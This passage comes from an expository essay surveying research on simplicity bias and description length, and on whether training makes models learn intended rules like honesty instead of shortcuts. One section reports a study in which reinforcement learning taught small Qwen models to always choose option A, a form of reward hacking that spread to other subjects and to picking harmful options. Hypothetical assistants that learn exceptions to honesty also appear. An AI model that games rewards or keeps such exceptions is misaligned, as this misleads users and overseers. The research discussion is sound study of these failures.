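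The selection claim is harder to judge. Since the two honesty rules agree on all the original examples, researchers would have to measure their lengths on other examples, using separate copies of the model, and then see which rule a fresh copy learns from the original ones. The same training algorithm would produce both the measured lengths and this result, even though the result isn't part of the measurement. If a quirk of the algorithm made rules about the first word of a message easy to learn, those rules would get short codes, and the model would also tend to learn them over others that fit the same data. The claim that training favors short rules would then be true, but only as another description of the quirk.

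## How training chooses among rules that fit the same examples

Training algorithms often seem to find simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones that fit the examples equally well. Researchers call this simplicity bias and have proposed two main causes. One is that many more settings of a network's parameters produce a given simple function than a given complex one, so a search through those settings is more likely to end at the simple one. The other is that gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the error, learns simple features first. Good evidence supports both, but "simple" means something different in each, and neither meaning quite matches the relative description length that the hypothesis depends on.

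### Why random networks compute simple functions

A function that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no can be written as a list of 128 answers, one for each of the 2^7 combinations of inputs. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and a network with random parameters computes one of them. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and two colleagues found that for small functions like these, the probability of getting a particular one falls exponentially as its complexity rises. They estimated complexity from how well the list of answers compresses. The function that always returns yes turns up often, while any particular function whose answers look random almost never does.

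The exact strength of this bias turns out to matter a great deal, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^−K, the two effects cancel:

$$P(K) \propto 2^{K} \times 2^{-K} = 1.$$

If there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, and the probability that a random network computes any particular one falls as 2^(−K), the network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would together be about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

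Earlier researchers could hardly vary the bias toward simple functions, so some other property of networks might have explained why they generalize. Mingard and colleagues used a type of network whose bias weakens when its initial parameters are more widely spread. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. A function picked at random from the 2^64 that fit the first half perfectly would perform at chance on the second half. When the target function was simple, networks with eight times the normal spread generalized significantly worse than normal networks, even though their simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. On very complex targets, both kinds did poorly. Networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs also generalized worse as the spread increased.

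Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent reaches a given function about as often as one would by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training examples. We can therefore estimate roughly how often training reaches a function that fits the examples by counting the parameter settings that produce it.

Suppose the same law held for behavioral rules, with lengths measured in the imaginary model's labels. The insurance exception adds 64 bits to plain honesty, so training would be 2^64 times as likely to produce the plain rule as the rule with that exception. But an exception made of four 16-bit labels can take 2^64 different forms, and together the rules with those exceptions would be as likely as the plain one. The training examples rule out some of them, and most of the rest would be too outlandish ever to matter. Still, the company could be nearly certain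 that its assistant hasn't learned the insurance exception, but have much less reason to think it has learned no exception at all.

The networks in these experiments started from random parameters, while fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model, and the functions that are common near that model's parameters may be quite different. Mingard and colleagues themselves suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a bias toward simplicity helps only if the data follow functions that are simple in a similar sense, and that it probably hurts on more random data.

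### Learning the strongest features first

The order in which gradient descent learns things is easiest to analyze in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. The data contain patterns of different strengths that link inputs to outputs. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) sets out the classical result that gradient descent, starting from small parameters, learns these patterns one at a time, strongest first. The time each takes is inversely proportional to its strength. Before each new pattern, training slows near a saddle point, where the error is almost flat although lower values lie nearby.

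Muon, a newer optimizer used for language models including DeepSeek-V4, largely removes this order. It makes each update equally large in every direction the update affects. In a simplified version of Muon, all the patterns grow at the same speed, so the weak ones, which have less far to grow, are complete first.

Dragutinović and colleagues then trained image classifiers on handwritten digits to which they had added one bright pixel, whose position also identified the digit. Networks trained with ordinary gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for much longer than those trained with Muon, which began using the pixel earlier and ended up depending on it more. Making the pixel brighter reversed this ranking, because the pixel was now the stronger feature. Ordinary gradient descent learned it first and did worse than Muon on images without it.

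In another of their experiments, networks had to translate the same four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, and training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. A network trained with ordinary gradient descent also gave the right outputs for the 35 pairings it had never seen. One trained with simplified Muon memorized the 14 and failed on the rest, although both networks fit the training data perfectly. The network that found the compact solution applied it further from its examples, as the reach claim would lead us to expect, but these were toy networks with no nonlinear units.

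The same tendency appears in more realistic models. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, typically learn how small groups of inputs interact before they learn how larger groups do, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) mentions a proposed explanation of simplicity bias across architectures, in which learning moves from one saddle point to the next. It also warns that the literature uses several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent.

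In the pixel experiment, brightening a pixel makes it a stronger feature, but the rule "look at where the pixel is" stays the same length in any ordinary language. Similarly, an assistant might learn honesty before an exception to it because honest conversations are common in the training data. This would look like a preference for the shorter rule.

### How the bias depends on the network

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) collects some competing definitions of a simple feature. One counts the straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. Others call a feature simple if it varies slowly across inputs, if a small model can learn it, or if a linear probe can read it from a network before training. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function. That is plausible for images and strings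 of bits, but none of the measures was designed for a rule about deception in a model that already has a concept of deception.

By 2024, researchers had good evidence that simplicity bias isn't a universal property of neural networks. *Neural Redshift* (2024) traced it to common components such as ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used an algorithm to design replacements for ReLUs, selecting those that made a network generalize best on a given kind of task. For image classification, the resulting units were nearly identical to ones already in wide use. For tables of data, where a small change such as a different day of the week can change the answer abruptly, the new units made networks learn more complex functions and predict better. New units also did better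 when networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, even though the images were the same.

Transformers seem to have a particularly strong bias. Paren compared them with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks without attention, on parity tasks, where the answer depends on whether the number of 1s at certain hidden positions is odd or even. Both learned a 16-bit parity rule perfectly from 8,000 of the 65,536 possible strings, although memorizing those 8,000 would have fit the training data just as well. When some labels were made wrong, the Transformers were better at ignoring the errors, but they had more trouble with longer parity rules.

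In a harder version, the strings contained five simple clues that were each right 60% of the time and one complex clue that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both MLPs and Transformers mostly failed to learn the reliable clue when it involved ten or more bits. Given a constant supply of fresh examples, the MLPs improved, but the Transformers often got worse. The Transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the difference can't be attributed to architecture alone. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) found a similar pattern between Transformers and LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences. Transformers were better at learning sparse parities from noisy inputs, but they failed on Boolean functions more generally, and controlled experiments linked this failure to their bias toward simple functions.

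### Shortcuts

A strong bias toward simple rules also makes a network prone to shortcuts. The standard example is a classifier that must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so the network can score well by detecting water, but it then mislabels a duck standing in a field. Robert Geirhos and colleagues described many such cases in 2020 under the name shortcut learning.

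According to Paren's summary, Harshay Shah and colleagues showed the same year that networks sometimes relied on the simplest feature alone, even when it was less predictive, and that this could hurt their accuracy. Common remedies, such as averaging several networks, did little to help. So a network can learn a simple rule that makes more errors than a complex one, and it would be useful to know how many more errors the simple rule can make before the network learns the complex one instead.

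### The crossover formula

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose an answer in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They apply the two-part code to N examples drawn from the same source. For a rule p, the expected total is

$$L(p) + N\,[H + D(p)].$$

L(p) is the length of the rule. H is the number of bits per label that nobody could avoid because the labels are partly unpredictable, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per label that the rule wastes by predicting less well than possible. Since H is the same for every rule, the best rule is the one that minimizes

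$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

The length is a one-time cost, while the cost of errors grows with every example. Take a short rule with length L₁ and excess D₁, and a longer but more accurate one with L₂ and D₂. Their totals are equal when L₁ + N·D₁ = L₂ + N·D₂, which gives the crossover point

$$N^* = \frac{L_2 - L_1}{D_1 - D_2}.$$

With fewer than N* examples the short rule has the lower total, and with more than N* the accurate one does.

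In a hypothetical case, a shortcut takes 50 bits to state and wastes 0.30 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 500 bits and wastes 0.05 bits per example. The crossover is then N* = 450 / 0.25 = 1,800 examples. If pre-training has already supplied the main concept in the intended rule, so that stating the rule takes only 90 bits, the crossover falls to 40 / 0.25 = 160 examples.

| Examples | Shortcut, 50 bits | Intended rule, 500 bits | Intended rule, 90 bits |
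|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 505 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 350 | 550 | 140 |
| 1,800 | 590 | 590 | 180 |
| 5,000 | 1,550 | 750 | 340 |

This is the most precise form of the hypothesis so far. The intended rule makes the same errors in both versions and differs only in its length relative to what the learner already knows. Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training shortens the rule in this way, though they didn't test it. Pre-training could also shorten the shortcut. If the shortcut took 10 bits instead of 50, the crossover would move back up to 320.

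In ordinary training, gradient descent reduces the errors on the training examples and never computes L(p). The formula describes a network's behavior only if simplicity bias acts like a penalty on length, which has to be tested by experiment.

### The colored-digit experiment

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits, where a network had to decide whether each digit was 5 or higher. Each image could contain three features:

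- The shape of the digit is the intended feature. The researchers could make it less reliable by flipping some of the labels.
- The digit's color, red or green, depends on the label, but in opposite ways in two "environments". If most images come from one environment, color alone is a fair guide to the label.
- A watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge, comes from a separate bank of random patterns for each environment. It reveals the environment, which in turn reveals how to read the color.

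To estimate each rule's length, they shuffled the other features so that only one was useful, and took the part of the prequential code length above the final loss. They also measured how much each rule's errors added to the code length on ordinary images. From these two measurements, they predicted the dataset size at which networks would switch from one rule to the other. They then trained new networks on ordinary images with all the features intact, and looked for the dataset size at which scrambling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than scrambling the other.

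In one setup, the images had no watermark, three quarters of them came from one environment, and the digit's shape always predicted the label. Networks with little data relied on color, and networks with more data switched to shape. In another setup, the environments were balanced, so color alone did not help predict the label, and 15% of the labels were flipped, so shape was right only 85% of the time. A network that memorized all 100 watermarks could combine them with color to get every label right, including the flipped ones. The networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had enough data.

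The switching points shifted as the formula predicts. Networks stopped using color sooner when it was less reliable, and they switched away from shape later when there were more watermark patterns to memorize. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in absolute terms. However, the networks switched gradually, while the formula predicts a sudden change. Near the crossover, they probably relied partly on each feature.

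This is the best quantitative support for the selection claim in this line of work, but it comes from very small, randomly initialized networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each. Since the estimated lengths reflect how quickly such a network learns each rule, we can't tell from this experiment whether the rules it learns quickly are also the ones people can state briefly.

### Too little data and too much

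The two setups show two ways a network can miss the intended rule. With too little data, the shortcut gives a shorter total description of the rule and examples together than the intended rule does. (With very little, memorizing the examples may give a shorter description than using any rule.) With too much data, a complicated rule tied to the circumstances of training can shorten the description of the examples by more than the rule's own extra length. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can sometimes protect a network from learning such a rule.

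Suppose the honest assistant's training conversations come from two call centers, and reviewers at the second let small flattering lies pass. The rule "be honest, unless the conversation looks like one from the second center" would fit the data better than plain honesty does. Suppose this rule takes 700 bits to describe and wastes only 0.01 bits per example. If honesty takes 500 bits and wastes 0.05 per example, as in the earlier case, the two rules have equal total lengths at 200 / 0.04 = 5,000 examples. The company would then get the intended rule only with between 1,800 and 5,000 conversations.

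If honesty takes 90 bits to describe, that window widens at both ends and runs from 160 examples to 15,250. A shorter intended rule therefore gives some protection against both failures. But a pre-trained model may also be good at recognizing which call center a conversation came from. If that brought the complicated rule down to 120 bits, that rule would take over at only 750 examples. The protection depends on the intended rule being short compared with its rivals, which pre-training doesn't guarantee.

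### When the true rule is available but longer

If two rules fit the training data equally well, D₁ equals D₂, so there is no crossover and the shorter rule always has the lower total. This helps with the insurance exception but hurts whenever the shorter rule is a shortcut.

Yang, Li and colleagues examine such a case in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026). They trained small Transformers of about 10 million parameters to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One group used ordinary chain of thought, where the model writes every intermediate step into one growing text and can see all of it. The other used recursion, where the model opens a fresh context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer.

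A chain-of-thought model has access to all the information the recursive model has, and more. Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought Transformer can imitate the recursive rule with only a constant number of extra layers and a constant-factor increase in parameters. Given enough data, the two groups did about equally well on new expressions like those in training.

After training on calculations of up to 595 tokens (the symbols a model reads and writes), the recursive model was right on 99.6% of calculations one and a half to two times that long, while the chain-of-thought model was right on 14.2%. Unfamiliar positions could also explain this result, because the models learned a separate code for each position in the text, and longer calculations include positions that never came up in training.

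A set of planted shortcuts gives cleaner evidence. In one, a subproblem returned a digit z, and the researchers built the training expressions so that the final answer always equaled z. For example, if z is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, the model keeps only the last digit, 1, and adding 2 gives 3. A model could do this arithmetic or copy the 3 from earlier in its text. At test time the researchers changed the number being added, say from 2 to 6, so that the right answer became 7 while copying still gave 3. The chain-of-thought model scored 100% on examples like those in training but only 7.0% on the altered ones, where it gave the copied digit 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to z when it produced the final answer, scored 87.3% on the altered examples.

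Across six shortcuts of this kind, the chain-of-thought models got at least 99.7% right in training conditions and at most 14.7% once the shortcut stopped working. The recursive models stayed at 86% or higher. Yang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, which leads a model to learn the shortcut even though the true rule is also available to it. They didn't measure the length of either rule in the trained networks, so the models may have learned the shortcut because attention can copy a digit easily, rather than because the shortcut has a shorter description.

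Recursion worked by hiding the information that the shortcut needed. That would be hard to do for honesty, because an assistant can't judge whether it is deceiving someone without knowing what people generally believe, and the conformist rule, "say what most people would accept as true", needs only that knowledge. Another remedy, based on the formula, is to add examples on which the two rules disagree. Suppose that the conformist rule takes 50 bits to describe and honesty takes 90, and that they predict equally well except in conversations about popular misconceptions, each of which takes 5 more bits to encode under the conformist rule. If one conversation in a thousand is of that kind, the crossover comes at 40 / 0.005 = 8,000 conversations. Only eight of those affect the choice between the rules, so eight conversations chosen to be about popular misconceptions would have the same effect.

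## Tests of whether simpler rules win in language models

Five years before the crossover formula appeared, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, 2021) tested whether language models need more counterexamples to overcome a shortcut when its description is short relative to the intended rule's. They measured how many bits a model needed to learn each of two features separately, then fine-tuned it on data where the features usually occurred together, and checked which one it used.

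### Two features in competition

They wanted to explain why BERT, a language model from 2018, used a shortcut when it had better information. When fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT relied on whether the sentences shared words, so it classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". The shortcut was right for only 90% of the training examples with this kind of overlap. Yet probes could identify who had done what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. *UNMASK* (2026) found that BERT and RoBERTa classifiers still rely on shared words, with all three random seeds tested.

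Lovering and colleagues distinguish a target feature, which always determines the right label, from a spurious feature, which usually accompanies it in the training data. Suppose an assistant should refuse dangerous requests, and most of the dangerous requests in its training data contain violent words. Danger is then the target feature, and violent wording is the spurious feature. Three simple rules treat four kinds of request as follows.

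| Request | Refuse if violently worded | Refuse if dangerous | Refuse if both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a neighbor | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| How to bake bread | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| How to kill a frozen computer program | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| How to make a neighbor's brakes fail | Answer | Refuse | Answer |

The frozen program is a separating example because it has the spurious feature but not the target feature. Lovering and colleagues varied the share of separating examples from 0 to 50% of the training data, and never trained on examples with only the target feature. They compared the two features by dividing the spurious feature's prequential code length by the target's, so a ratio above 1 means the target has the shorter code.

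The first experiment trained a small LSTM from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits to learn from 200,000 examples. One target feature, the presence of the number 1, took 290 bits, and the network made no errors once one example in a thousand separated it from the spurious feature. Another target, that the first and last numbers matched, took about 398,000 bits, and the network failed to learn it even when a large share of the examples separated the two features. Guessing every label would have taken only 200,000 bits. The higher figure reflects overfitting, as the network learned incorrect patterns from early examples and then made confident mistakes on later ones. The matching rule therefore had a very long description for this network, although a person can state it in a few words.

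In the main experiment, BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and an LSTM with pre-trained GloVe word vectors had to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one dataset, the target feature was subject-verb agreement, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, and changing "wound" to "wounds" removes only the target feature. The researchers built 20 such datasets, each starting with 2,000 sentences, so a share of 1% meant about 20 separating sentences.

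For each dataset, they found the smallest share of training examples separating the target feature from the spurious one that a model needed to classify almost perfectly. Models needed a smaller share when the target's description was shorter relative to the spurious feature's. The rank correlation between the length ratio and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for the GloVe model and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was the easier feature to extract, models used it even if no training example separated the two. This directly supports the selection claim, since both features fit all the training data and the model learned the shorter one.

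The target's own length was a much weaker predictor, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.48, so developers also need to know the length of the most likely shortcut. The difference between the two lengths gave similar results to their ratio, which is encouraging for the crossover formula because that formula depends on the difference.

Part of the correlation comes from how Lovering and colleagues measured length, because they trained the whole model, not just a probe, to detect each feature. For the grammar datasets, they measured the target's length by training the model to tell sentences with both features from separating sentences, which is the same distinction it has to learn in the main experiment. They also say they have not shown that extractability is the cause, and suggest testing this by first training a model on a related task that makes the target easier to extract.

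*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) gives some indirect evidence on whether simpler rules win. It fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on sentences that fit a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. The models preferred the grammatical rule only after abundant pre-training, as one would expect if pre-training shortens the description of that rule.

### Reinforcement learning and the missing cases

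*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce text that earns a high score. GPT-2 had to continue film reviews, and a scoring model rewarded positive text if the prompt had the target feature and negative text if it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

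The pattern was the same. GPT-2 needed no separating examples for the most extractable target. As targets became harder to extract, it needed 1% separating examples in a task about the words "film" and "movie", 5% in the rating task and 50% in a task that involved counting spaces. The researchers dropped runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature, so these figures cover only runs in which training had basically worked.

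Cruz and colleagues also tested prompts with the target feature alone, which Lovering and colleagues had not done in their grammar experiments. Adding separating examples also helped GPT-2 with these prompts in the rating task, but not in most of the other tasks, even where GPT-2 had learned to handle the separating examples themselves. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to treat each kind of training prompt separately or picked up the wrong feature.

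The rule in the last column of the table, "refuse if both", also fits every kind of example that the models trained on, and it is longer than "refuse if dangerous". If GPT-2 learned a rule of this form, the longer rule won. Perhaps training finds the shortcut first and then modifies it to fit the separating examples, without ever switching to the target. A company that added harmless questions about killing frozen programs might then find that its assistant stops refusing needlessly but still explains how to sabotage brakes. The grammar experiments can't rule this out either, since a model that required both features would have scored perfectly on every test sentence.

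### Newer tests of shortcuts

These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on a current one. In the closest follow-up, *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) again used BERT and RoBERTa, this time for reading comprehension. They trained the models on questions that several shortcuts could answer, and tested them on questions where only one worked.

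Models mostly preferred the shortcuts with shorter codes. When they had to find an answer in a passage, they favored looking in the first sentence. For BERT on one dataset, the code for this shortcut was about 6,300 bits long, compared with about 12,000 for either matching words or matching the type of answer. For RoBERTa on another dataset, however, matching words took slightly fewer bits than looking in the first sentence. On multiple-choice questions, models ended up relying more on a telltale word in the right option than on how many words an option shared with the passage. For BERT, the telltale word took about 520 bits and the overlap about 4,160. But the models relied more on overlap early in training, so the shortcut a model learns first isn't always the one with the shortest code. Shinoda and colleagues think that Transformers may have a built-in ability to detect overlap, while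 they need hundreds of training steps to learn that a particular word is informative.

Shinoda and colleagues also found that easier shortcuts needed fewer counterexamples to dislodge them, whereas Lovering and colleagues' results would suggest they need more. The necessary share of counterexamples was 70% for the first-sentence shortcut, 80% for the telltale word and 90% for overlap. The studies' different criteria may explain the conflict. Lovering and colleagues looked for near-perfect performance, while Shinoda and colleagues looked for the point where a model did equally well on questions where the shortcut worked and questions where it failed. If the questions where it failed are harder for other reasons, equal scores may require many counterexamples, however long the shortcut's description is.

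More recent models also learn shortcuts that seem to have very short descriptions, though the evidence here doesn't include measurements in bits. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. On test questions with shuffled options, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, compared with 67% for a copy trained on shuffled options. The larger models mostly kept solving the problems.

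Llama 3.1 8B could reach 82% accuracy but fell to 31% when trained with the correct answer always at A. This counts against the argument that solving the problem is the shorter rule for a model already good at mathematics. The puzzle seen in BERT also reappeared in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which often worked out the right number and then chose the wrong option. This happened on 66% of test questions according to an automated judge and on 19% according to a numerical check.

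The rule "choose A" also spread well beyond mathematics. On 50 questions from other subjects, the smaller Qwen model's rate of choosing A rose from 27% to 77%. When given a choice between a harmful option and honest work, it chose the harmful option in 84% of samples if that was option A and in none if it was option B. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, the model still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects in two of three runs. A short rule thus applied widely and partly survived further training, as the reach and persistence claims predict. However, it was the wrong rule, and Mishra and colleagues did not compare it with a longer one.

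### Rules of known logical length

Another approach uses rules whose length researchers can count without training anything. "Large and red" needs one logical operator, while "large and red, or small and blue" needs three. Jacob Feldman found in 2000 that people have more trouble learning concepts whose shortest logical formula is longer. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, looked for the same effect in language models that learn from examples in a prompt.

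Each prompt defined an invented word, "bnik", through ten positive and ten negative examples. One example might state that Alice, who has 3 of 10 apples, does not have bnik of the apples. The model then had to judge a new case. The researchers built the concepts from comparisons, multiplication, "and" and "or", sorted them into five classes by the number of operators, and sampled 18 concepts from each class. "Less than 5" has one operator, and "between 5 and 10" has three, because it joins two comparisons with "and".

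| Model | Correlation between operators and accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.961 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.898 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2 7B | −0.884 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2 72B | −0.854 | 0.065 |

Average accuracy fell from 83% in the simplest class to 66% in the most complex for Gemma 2 9B, and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2 72B. The correlations look stronger than those of Lovering and colleagues, but each is calculated from only five class averages, which leave out the differences among concepts in the same class.

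The count of operators also measures a concept's length in the researchers' language, which may differ from the model's. Wang and colleagues discarded any concept that differed from a simpler one in only a few cases. "More than 5, except 7" would not have qualified, because a model that had learned only "more than 5" would score almost as well. That was sensible for their purposes, but it excludes rules like the insurance exception.

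Their models also never had to choose between two rules that both fit. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 that choice in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. The prompts contained strings of five to seven bits, with labels that fit both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three specific bits". On a new string where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 tended to follow the first-bit rule. When the examples fit only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule.

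To find out where such a preference comes from, Deora and colleagues trained small Transformers on random sequences of symbols. In an order-1 sequence, the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it, and in an order-3 sequence it depends on the previous three. Any order-1 process is also a special case of an order-3 process, so the more complex explanation always fits. A learner that follows Bayes' rule still prefers the simpler one, because with V possible symbols and a sequence of length T, an explanation of order s carries a penalty of about

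$$\frac{V^{s}(V-1)}{2}\log_2 T \text{ bits}.$$

With three symbols and a sequence of length 300, this comes to about 25 bits for order 1 and 222 bits for order 3. If both fit equally well, the simpler explanation is favored by almost 200 bits.

Transformers trained on both kinds of sequence behaved like this learner. Those trained only on order-3 sequences did not, and failed to use the simpler explanation even when it was correct. The preference therefore depended on training on simple tasks as well as complex ones, and the architecture alone did not produce it. GPT-4 may have acquired its preference from training on text in which simple patterns are common.

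Learning from a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so these experiments show which rules a model tends to infer before any further training. But gradient descent can build new features over thousands of steps, and fine-tuned behavior has to persist without the examples in the prompt. Neither study fine-tuned its models to check whether they would learn the same rules, and neither provides evidence about the persistence claim.

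### Different rules from the same data

A measure that predicts well on average may still fail for a single training run. BERT's correlation of −0.82 leaves about a third of the variation in ranks unexplained, and GPT-2's −0.50 leaves three quarters. A company usually trains and releases one assistant, so it needs to know what that assistant learned.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every string in the training data either had properly nested parentheses or had unequal numbers of opening and closing ones. A model could therefore classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. All 270 got at least 99% right on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested the models on strings like "())(", which have equal numbers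 of each parenthesis but aren't properly nested.

Of the 270 models, 66 accepted every such string, as a model that counts would. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as a model that checks nesting would. The others included 18 that looked only at the first symbol, and many that followed one of the main rules to some degree. Counting is the shorter rule to write out, because proper nesting requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and also that no closing parenthesis comes too early. If written length alone determined which rule a model learned, all the models would have counted.

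The number of layers strongly affected which rule a model learned. Of the 66 perfect counters, 61 had one layer, and no one-layer model learned nesting. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that people often expect to favor simple solutions, pushed one-layer and three-layer models toward counting but two-layer models toward nesting. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on such settings. This is compatible with the hypothesis, which defines description length relative to the learner, but researchers would have to measure that length again for every configuration.

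Changing only the order of the training data, or only the initial parameters, often moved a model's score on the new strings by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90. This variation is harder to explain by description length, because two runs that differ only in data order start from the same model. Any length measured before training is therefore the same for both runs, and could at best predict how often each rule wins.

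The 18 models that classified new strings by their first symbol raise a different problem for the selection claim, which assumes that a model has one rule that fits the training data and that it also applies in new situations. The first-symbol rule would have misclassified half of the negative training strings, so these models can't have used it there. They apparently had at least two ways of classifying strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

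Looking inside the trained models helped more. In some models, attention heads (components that control which symbols the model draws on) tracked nesting errors in ordinary strings. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings, but about a third of the models that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

Language models also vary between runs, though perhaps less than networks this small. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used a test of social stereotypes to compare models pre-trained with different random seeds. Their overall scores differed by about 4 percentage points, but their scores for bias about physical appearance differed by about 19.

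The order of training stages also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, then trained most of them to find a different object. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, swapping the stages could substantially change the agents' final preferences. Shape usually guided the agents more than color, although naming a color takes no more words than naming a shape. An assistant trained to be honest and then persuasive might similarly differ from one trained in the reverse order. A constraint's description length relative to the model could in principle reflect this history, because the first stage changes the model, but only if someone measures the length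 again before the second stage.

### More structure, worse generalization

Some measures add up everything a model has learned, such as Finzi and colleagues' estimate of absorbed structure. This estimate has encouraged the idea that pre-training on data with more learnable structure should improve out-of-distribution performance. In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) constructed a case in which the model trained on data with more learnable structure did worse out of distribution.

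Each 64-symbol training sequence had a long background section followed by six symbols, which included two test symbols and an answer. In informative sequences, the answer showed whether the two test symbols belonged to the same hidden group. Dataset A had a rich, repetitive background and only 10% informative sequences, while Dataset B had a much plainer background and 95% informative sequences. Li trained a small Transformer on each dataset, froze it, and trained a probe to predict the answer from its activations. The final test changed the background and kept the rule for the answer.

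Li's proxy for total structure was essentially how well the model predicted new sequences from its own dataset. A's repetitive background made its sequences easy to predict, so the proxy favored A, while the test could favor B. Two further experiments used datasets that differed in only one respect.

| Experiment | A's lead on the proxy | B's lead in test accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
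| Main, first seed | 1.24 | −0.6 |
| Main, second seed | 1.24 | 24.9 |
| Main, third seed | 1.22 | 47.4 |
| Only the backgrounds differ, average | 1.27 | 0.6 |
| Only the informative part differs, average | −0.04 | 1.6 |

The proxy ranked the datasets in the wrong order in two of three seeds. The fourth row partly explains this, since a richer background raised the proxy score but barely improved the test result. The last row is more puzzling, because with equal backgrounds B led by only 1.6 points even though a far larger share of its sequences was informative. The large leads in the main experiment therefore seem to have also required B's plain background.

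The main comparison may also favor B unfairly. Answers in uninformative sequences are random, so if A's test sequences are as rarely informative as its training sequences, even a perfect predictor would score only about 55% on them. Li also trained and tested the probe on informative sequences alone, which removes that limit. B still scored higher in all three seeds, by about 2, 27 and 48 points, but this restriction left the probe for A with far fewer training examples.

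As Li says, the result is an existence proof for one synthetic setup, and such proxies can still work when the structure in the data is relevant to the task. It doesn't contradict Lovering and colleagues, because the proxy ranks whole datasets and they compared the lengths of two particular features. But researchers could make the same mistake with behavioral constraints. If they estimated the length of honesty from how many bits a model absorbs from entire honest conversations, they would also be counting tone, formatting and product names. Encoding only the verdicts would leave most of that out.

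## Whether human values are among a model's simple concepts

A bias toward short rules helps developers only if the constraints they want are short when stated in the model's own concepts. The imaginary model already had a concept of deceiving, so it matters whether real models acquire such concepts and whether their versions match people's.

### Concepts that many learners would find

The most optimistic answer is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he splits the hypothesis into claims about the world, learners and people.

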